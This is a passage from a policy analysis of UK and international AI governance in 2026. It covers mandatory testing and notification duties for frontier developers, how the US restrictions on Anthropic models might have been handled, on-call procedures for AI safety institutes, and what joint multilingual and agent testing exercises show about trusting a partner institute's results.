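Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. The committee agrees in its report that firms outside Britain's jurisdiction build most of the advanced models, and wants an international convention as well as domestic law. It disagrees with Reynolds about what Britain should do in the meantime. Byrne replied to him that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

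Reynolds rejected compulsory testing, but the government has been more open to compulsory reporting. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, it promised to consider how operators and others could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The bill deals with the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so it is a rather indirect way to regulate a frontier developer.

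Sources disagree about how indirect the power is. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company relies on its model. If Smith is right, ministers asked for a power in October that comes close to the one Reynolds rejected in December, though they might still never use it against an American developer, for the reasons Reynolds gave.

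Telecompaper reports that the British government has also committed to restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. That covers the United States, Canada, Australia and the EU, but leaves out Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, which all belong to the International Network. Britain could therefore require a developer to report an incident and then be unable to send the report to Japan. A drafter who wants UK AISI to brief the excluded institutes should ask for a specific exception, or get the developer to agree to send them its own copy.

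### When the home government forbids disclosure

A British or European law requiring developers to provide this information would be easiest to enforce if the US government did not object. If it did object, the result would depend on what it had done.

The June order stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners the models, but not from publishing a statement about the order. A foreign law requiring Anthropic to report the restriction would therefore not have conflicted with the order, but one requiring it to hand over Mythos 5 for testing would have.

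The White House only made a request in September, so Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't have claimed that US law left them no choice. A British regulator with the power to compel access would therefore have had a good case against them. But the companies also had to consider what the Commerce Department might do if they refused the White House. Washington could also have replaced the request with an order within hours, so a British legal victory might have led to a stricter restriction.

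If the US government did forbid a company to disclose information that another country's law required, the company would have to break one of the two laws. The US Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), in which a Swiss company suing in the United States failed to produce bank records because Swiss law prohibited it. The Court held that the lower court should not have dismissed the case for that reason, since the company had tried in good faith to comply, but accepted that the missing records might still count against the company at trial. A European or British court might take a similar view of a developer that had asked Washington for permission and been refused. That would be fair to the developer, but the institute would still not have the information.

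The EU code lets developers remove material from their reports to the AI Office when national security laws that apply to them require it. The Commission could use its strongest power and take the model off the European market, but in June the American order had already done so.

Governments have solved a similar problem by agreement. American law used to prevent US technology companies from giving the content of emails directly to British police, who had to ask the US government for help and could wait months. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allowed the US government to lift that barrier for countries it trusted. Britain signed an agreement in 2019 that took effect in October 2022. British authorities investigating serious crime can now send orders straight to the companies.

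An AI version could be much simpler. The US government would promise not to stop developers from giving named institutes the basic facts about a release or restriction, and each partner's law would require developers to supply those facts. The US government could still withhold technical details. But partners would still need an agreement with the US government, so a legal duty can't remove a country's dependence on the developer's home government in the cases where that dependence does the most harm.

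### Would the developer leave?

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith takes this as evidence that regulation is already slowing access. The figures support the government's position less than they appear to, because Britain had no frontier AI law that could explain its 7%. The AI Act is only one of several possible causes of the four-point gap between Britain and the EU, along with data protection law, competition law and other differences between the two markets.

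The figures also show that 89% of releases reached the EU without a delay. But an average over all releases may not reflect what happens to the few most capable models, the ones institutes care about.

A developer seems unlikely to leave Britain entirely over a testing law. Suppose it sells £600 million of services a year there, and £60 million of that depends on offering its newest model rather than the previous one. If it releases a model every 12 weeks and the law delays each British launch by four weeks, it loses about a third of the £60 million, or £20 million a year. Withholding its newest models from Britain would cost it £60 million a year, and leaving would cost it £600 million. A developer whose only objection was the delay would therefore probably accept it, but one that feared large fines or a dispute with the US government might withhold its newest models.

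Complying with a duty to send a notice would take somebody a few hours. A developer seems very unlikely to give up even the £60 million to avoid that, particularly if it already sends the AI Office much the same information.

UK AISI's early access to models is more at risk than their release in Britain, because a developer that stops giving the institute models loses free testing by skilled people but no customers. Reynolds's best argument is therefore that a law could make companies' lawyers wary of an institute that had been a helpful partner. Staff who used to mention problems by telephone might start sending them through the legal department.

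The committee's side can fairly reply that UK AISI lost its early access in September without any British law to provoke it. Good relations with developers did not protect the institute from a decision in Washington. This weakens the case against legislating, but it does not show that a law would have preserved the access, since the White House was the obstacle.

On this evidence, a duty to notify is worth having and carries little risk. The case for compulsory testing before release is less clear for a country of Britain's size acting alone, and testing would be much safer to require if several countries did so together. In the week before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for such testing to become the norm, Constantin reports. A norm need not be a law, but if enough governments adopted it, a developer would gain little by avoiding any one country.

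### What the developer can't tell anyone

A developer can share only what it knows. In June, a legal duty to share information would have required the developer to hand over the Commerce Department's letter, but this would not have revealed which of the competing reasons for the order was the real one.

The table compares the duties by what an institute would get from each, assuming that the home government does not interfere.

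| Duty on the developer | Planned release | Access to the model | Test results | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator when training passes a threshold (EU) | Early, but without a date | No | No | No |
| Report on the model at launch (EU, California) | On the day, or shortly before | No | The developer's own | No |
| Report serious incidents (EU and the state laws) | No | No | Only after something goes wrong | No |
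| Open the model to the regulator on demand (EU) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Submit to testing before release (rejected by Reynolds) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pass on government orders and requests (proposed below) | No | No | No | Yes, once the developer knows |

None of the existing duties discussed here covers the last column. A legislature could fill that gap with one clause, such as "A developer that supplies a frontier model in this country must inform the institute of any government order or request that will limit its use, testing or supply here. It must do so as soon as the law allows, and before it limits access." The developer would also have to say what it will switch off.

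Such a clause might help a developer that wants to warn its partners without annoying Washington. In September, a company with a legal duty could have told UK AISI about the White House request, then explained to the White House that British law required the disclosure. American officials might not have liked this, but they would have found it harder to treat the disclosure as disloyal.

The words "as the law allows" weaken the clause, because a government can order a developer to stay silent. Technology companies have faced the same difficulty with secret surveillance orders, and some responded by regularly publishing a statement that they had received none. If the statement failed to appear, readers could infer that the company had received an order. A legislature could similarly require developers to send the institute a monthly statement that they have not been ordered to withhold information.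 If a statement didn't arrive, the institute would at least know to call its contacts in Washington. The signal would be crude, since a developer might simply miss the deadline, and an American court might decide that deliberately leaving out the statement amounts to disclosure.

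## Acting on a notice and testing the arrangement

A notice may arrive late on a Friday night and give the recipient only 90 minutes before the model goes offline. The recipient needs a written checklist because most of the steps involve people who will be asleep, on holiday or unaware that the arrangement exists.

### The first hour

The duty officer should first confirm that the notice is genuine by calling the number listed in the arrangement, not one printed in the notice, which a forger could have put there. The officer can also use the call to ask about any fields the sender left blank.

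The institute's testers need to hear about the notice next. They should save the full transcripts of their tests, along with the prompts, the exact model version, the settings and the scoring code. They can score transcripts later but can't produce new ones once the model is gone, so a team with an hour left should spend it collecting answers from the model. The institute's lawyers should already have checked whether the contract with the developer lets it keep these records after access ends.

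If the notice doesn't exempt testers, the officer should ask for an exemption straight away, naming the accounts and the tests still running. An official in Washington is more likely to approve access for ten named accounts for two weeks than "continued access for the institute".

Ministers need half a page covering what is happening, when it starts, who loses access, what nobody knows yet and what they may say in public.

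### The first day and the first week

On the first day, the national cybersecurity agency should send operators the precautions the sender has cleared for them. Each government department should check which of its services use the model, and operators should start moving urgent work to their fallback. Someone also has to ask the developer exactly what it will switch off.

By the end of the week, the institute should have a new plan for its interrupted tests. It can continue them under an exemption, ask the home institute to run them, or move them to another model. If a restriction follows the discovery of a jailbreak, moving the tests lets the institute try the same technique on models that are still available and see whether the problem is limited to one model.

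A notice of a planned release is less urgent. The institute can confirm it the next working day, then reserve staff and computing power and check which version it will receive. The AI Security Institute summarises advice that INESIA, the French institute, has published on testing with limited resources. INESIA recommends that evaluators first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests to see whether deeper testing is worthwhile.

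### Which institutes could manage this

Keeping a duty officer and a deputy on call takes eight people if each person serves one week in four. This would be a heavy burden for a small institute but is easy for UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and government funding that The Star put at £360 million.

Most of the other published figures date from when governments set up or expanded their institutes. Canada announced C$50 million over five years in 2024, or about C$10 million a year, and Australia announced A$29.9 million in late 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US institute in 2024. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many work on regulation and policy. The figures cover different periods and duties, so they only roughly indicate which institutes could test a model at short notice.

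South Korea's institute evaluated 42 models in 16 months, according to 이, an average of one every 11 or 12 days. An institute working at that pace could probably fit in an unexpected test, though perhaps not an in-depth one.

Computing time need not be the main obstacle. In their latest joint study, the South Korean and Singaporean institutes each ran 360 tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The slowest combination of model and task averaged about 13 minutes a run. Even at that pace, one computer running one institute's tests in sequence would have finished in just over three days. Writing realistic tasks and checking the results takes people much longer.

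Smaller institutes could ask their national cybersecurity agency to receive notices at night, since many of these agencies already have someone on duty. The agency would confirm the notice and wake one named person at the institute. This would cost little, but it would work only if the agency's night staff knew what an exemption for testers is and why it can't wait until morning.

### What the joint tests show about trusting a partner's results

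A partner that has lost access to a model, or never had it, must rely on others' tests. Members of the International Network have run three joint exercises, and South Korea and Singapore have since run two of their own. All five were mainly about testing methods, and none involved an urgent notice.

| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Languages and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics and reading comprehension; the US also tested knowledge in 14 languages |
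| Multilingual safety, 2025 | Singapore (lead), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, in ten languages |
| Agents, third exercise | The same nine, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two unnamed open models for hacking | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |
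| Data leaks, January 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | Three unnamed models | 11 office, customer-service and personal scenarios |
| Data leaks, June 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | Three unnamed models | 12 scenarios of the same kind |

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9% on school mathematics in the first exercise, while the British and American teams got about 95% and 96%. The teams shared code and output logs and found a simple mistake. They had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Reading comprehension scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, but there the teams had deliberately used different prompts, and the Americans had spent longer improving theirs.

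*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders in the second exercise found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. An AI model graded the same answers and disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu. In these cases it had often passed an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An institute should therefore be cautious about a partner's result if only an AI model has graded it, especially in a language that the partner's staff don't read.

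Taking part in an exercise does not necessarily prepare an institute to test alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya's institute graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools.

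The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which were harder to grade. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. The two AI graders disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks. On one set of hacking challenges, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other model's. Some of those failures may therefore reflect the test more than the model. The paper is also inconsistent about which model did worse when its answers were more random, with its analysis naming one and its summary the other.

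South Korea and Singapore then ran the same scenarios on separately built systems, which is the closest example here of two institutes checking each other. In the January round, one model was fully safe in 57% of Singapore's runs and 35% of South Korea's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the difference to how each side set up the exercise and the software around the model.

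The gap persisted in June, though the institutes had tried to align their systems. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the Singapore-written scenarios, the best model was both fully correct and fully safe in 35 of Singapore's 60 runs and 21 of South Korea's 60. On a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 100 tries. The institutes' results differed in how often the model did the job correctly, but were almost identical on safety, with 60 fully safe runs in Singapore and 59 in South Korea.

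They also ranked the three models in the same order on that combined measure, for both the Singapore-written and the Korean-written scenarios. But on the Korean-written scenarios, they disagreed about which model met the most individual criteria for correctness.

An institute can use some kinds of results from a partner more safely than others. It can accept that a flaw exists if the partner sends a transcript and somebody else can reproduce the flaw. It can give some weight to a finding that a new model is more dangerous than a familiar one. It should not compare a partner's percentage with its own threshold for action unless both use the same tasks, software and grading. A report that testers found nothing is the weakest evidence, since a broken test can give the same result.

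*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, may narrow these gaps. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, but accepts that testers may need different prompts to get each model's best performance. The guide does not cover tests of agents or attempts to break safeguards, the tests most relevant to the American restrictions of 2026. The Network's members plan to work on agents next.

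In the meantime, partners could calibrate their systems by each running the same 20 tasks ten times on an older public model every three months and sharing the transcripts. If two institutes' scores usually differ by five points, a 20-point difference on a new model would be a good reason for them to call each other. CAISI's participation would be especially valuable because the United States is not listed as a participant in the second and third exercises, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written.

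### Running the procedure on the June order

The June order is a hard test because the US government acted so quickly. This run uses the minimum rule, under which partners hear no later than the developer. It also assumes that:

- the Commerce Department tells the American duty officer as it sends the letter
- Anthropic uses the full 90 minutes and decides within half an hour to switch both models off for everyone
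- UK AISI and the South Korean internet security agency, KISA, still have access that evening
- the duty officers in London and Seoul answer within ten minutes.

The clock starts at 21:21 UTC, when the letter reached Anthropic.

| Time (UTC) | What happens under the arrangement |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 June, 21:21 | The American duty officer sends partners the model, the requirement, the start time and a contact |
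| 21:31 | London and Seoul call back and confirm the notice |
| 21:40 | UK AISI saves its records and runs its most urgent prompts; KISA exports its scan results |
| 21:50 | Anthropic tells partners that both models will go offline for everyone |
| 22:00 | Ministers receive half a page; London and Seoul ask for exemptions |
| 22:51 | Both models go offline |
| Saturday 13 June, 21:21 | The full notice is due, with the main reason, the legal basis and a review date |

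Partners would have gained 90 minutes' warning but no extra days of testing. The warning would still have let UK AISI save its work, and the South Korean science ministry would have had the terms of the order by Saturday morning. Allies would have had an official reason by Saturday night, two days before Reuters saw the letter.

There is no evidence that officials had decided by 10 June, when the model had been public for only a day. If they had, the normal 48 hours' notice would have given KISA and the South Korean companies in Project Glasswing time to finish some scans and move others.

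An exemption for testers could have saved much more time, giving UK AISI up to 12 more working days with the models before the licence requirement ended on 30 June. But it would not have helped if Anthropic had still switched off the whole service. Developers therefore need to give exempt testers a separate access route that can keep running when the rest of the service is off.

### Running the procedure on the September request

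The date of the White House request is not public, so this run needs a bigger assumption. Suppose the Office of the National Cyber Director telephoned Anthropic at 15:00 UTC on Monday 31 August, the day before Mythos 5.1 launched, and told the American duty officer at the same time. The notice would have described a request with no legal force, made to protect the security of American systems and due for review on 14 September.

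The notice would have reached London at 4 pm (15:00 UTC) on a public holiday. In this scenario, the British duty officer confirms it by 15:10 UTC. At 15:30, UK AISI calls Anthropic, which says that it will comply. The minister has a brief by 17:00 and knows that any complaint should go to Washington. On Tuesday morning, UK AISI moves the staff it had reserved for Mythos 5.1 to other work, such as GPT-6 Astra. On 14 September, the US government either lets British testing begin or renews the request and explains why.

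The British government would have known about the request 24 days before Politico reported it. If officials actually made the request on 21 September, the government would have known only three days before the report, but that would still have been early enough for the institute to learn that it might not receive the three models launching on the 22nd.

The notice alone would not have given UK AISI a model to test. The US government would also have had to limit its head start, for example to two weeks. UK AISI could then have started testing Mythos 5.1 on 15 September rather than about 12 October, gaining up to 19 working days. It had paused its own riskiest cyber tests until about the start of October, so it would have had perhaps seven days for those.

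| Promise | Warning gained | Testing gained |
|---|---|---|
| June: notice when the developer hears | 90 minutes | None |
| June: 48 hours' notice, if officials had decided by then | 2 days | None |
| June: notice, plus an exemption that works | 90 minutes | Up to 12 working days |
| September: notice only | 24 days before the press report; 3 if the request came later | None |
| September: notice, plus a two-week limit on US review | The same | Up to 19 working days on Mythos 5.1 |

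In both cases the US government would have been free to make the same decision. Partners would still have lost access to the models in June, and Anthropic could still have complied with the request in September.

Earlier notice might have shortened the September request. The reversal became public 17 days after Politico's story. If British lobbying had started on 31 August and taken just as long, the request would have ended on 17 September, before three more models launched. This estimate may be too optimistic, because publicity probably helped the British case and a confidential notice would have produced none.

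### How the arrangement could fail

If notices keep arriving after the news, recipients can easily tell from the timestamps, provided they record when they first heard of each restriction from any source. The remedy depends on the cause. A sender who was waiting for a signature needs advance authority to send the basic fields. If the sender learned of the restriction from a newspaper, an office that hears about restrictions sooner should send the notices instead.

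Vague reasons are harder to measure because a form that gives only "national security" as the reason can look complete without helping anyone decide what to do. A simple check is to give the notice to a colleague who hasn't followed the news and ask whether the institute should patch systems, test safeguards or wait. If the colleague can't tell, the reason is too vague.

The White House's handling of its voluntary testing framework suggests that vague reasons are a real risk. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also made the September request about UK AISI. That office may not volunteer explanations to a partner, even in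 confidence.

The most serious failure is for a government to stay silent about the hardest cases, because the arrangement can still seem to be working well. A government might promptly notify its partners of ten routine releases but not of the one restriction that matters. Partners can look for gaps by comparing the notices with press reports and developers' own messages. Once a year, the home government should also give them a list of every order and request covered by the arrangement, including any it failed to report, though partners would still have to trust the list.

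A leak may appear in a newspaper or as unusual trading in a company's shares. It may also show indirectly, when a sender who suspects a leak starts sending notices later and making them shorter without explaining why. Partners who see this should ask about it early, since the sender may be wrong about who was responsible.

Messages usually go unread for ordinary reasons, such as an expired password, an official who has changed jobs or an institute that has moved to another department. An automatic receipt shows only that a computer received the message, so the sender should telephone if nobody confirms a notice within 15 minutes.

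### What to measure

The partners should publish four measures each year, leaving out any details that are still confidential.

The **median lead time** is the middle value when the partners put all lead times in order, counting late notices as negative and placing missing ones at the bottom. Suppose a government sends five notices of restrictions, four with lead times of 48, 46, 24 and 1.5 hours and one that is six hours late. The median is 24 hours. If the government also imposed two restrictions without any notice, the median falls to 1.5 hours, so leaving out the missing notices would make the arrangement look far better than it was.

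**Share of restrictions notified before they take effect.** In the same example, the share falls from 80% to 57% when the two missing notices are counted. For 2026, the public record contains no official advance notice to allies of any of the three main American interventions, so the score is zero out of three. Private warnings, if there were any, might raise it. The share should be calculated over every restriction the arrangement covers. Otherwise, a government could score 100% by notifying only the easy ones.

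Three restrictions a year are too few to show whether the system works, so partners also need drills. Four unannounced drills a year would give a group of five partners 20 response times. At least one drill should fall on a weekend, and one should use a forged notice to see whether the duty officer calls back. Reasonable targets would be 15 minutes to confirm a notice, an hour to reach a tester and four hours to send precautions to operators. The slowest response deserves the most attention, because the average can be fast even when one country's officer didn't answer.

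Breaches include leaks, leaks reported late, and any use of a notice for trade or to help a domestic company. The entry for each breach should record how long the recipient took to report it. A clean record proves little at first, because even if every notice had a 10% chance of leaking, ten in a row would stay secret about 35% of the time. A sender should therefore assess its partners' access controls as well as their records before trusting them with more sensitive evidence.
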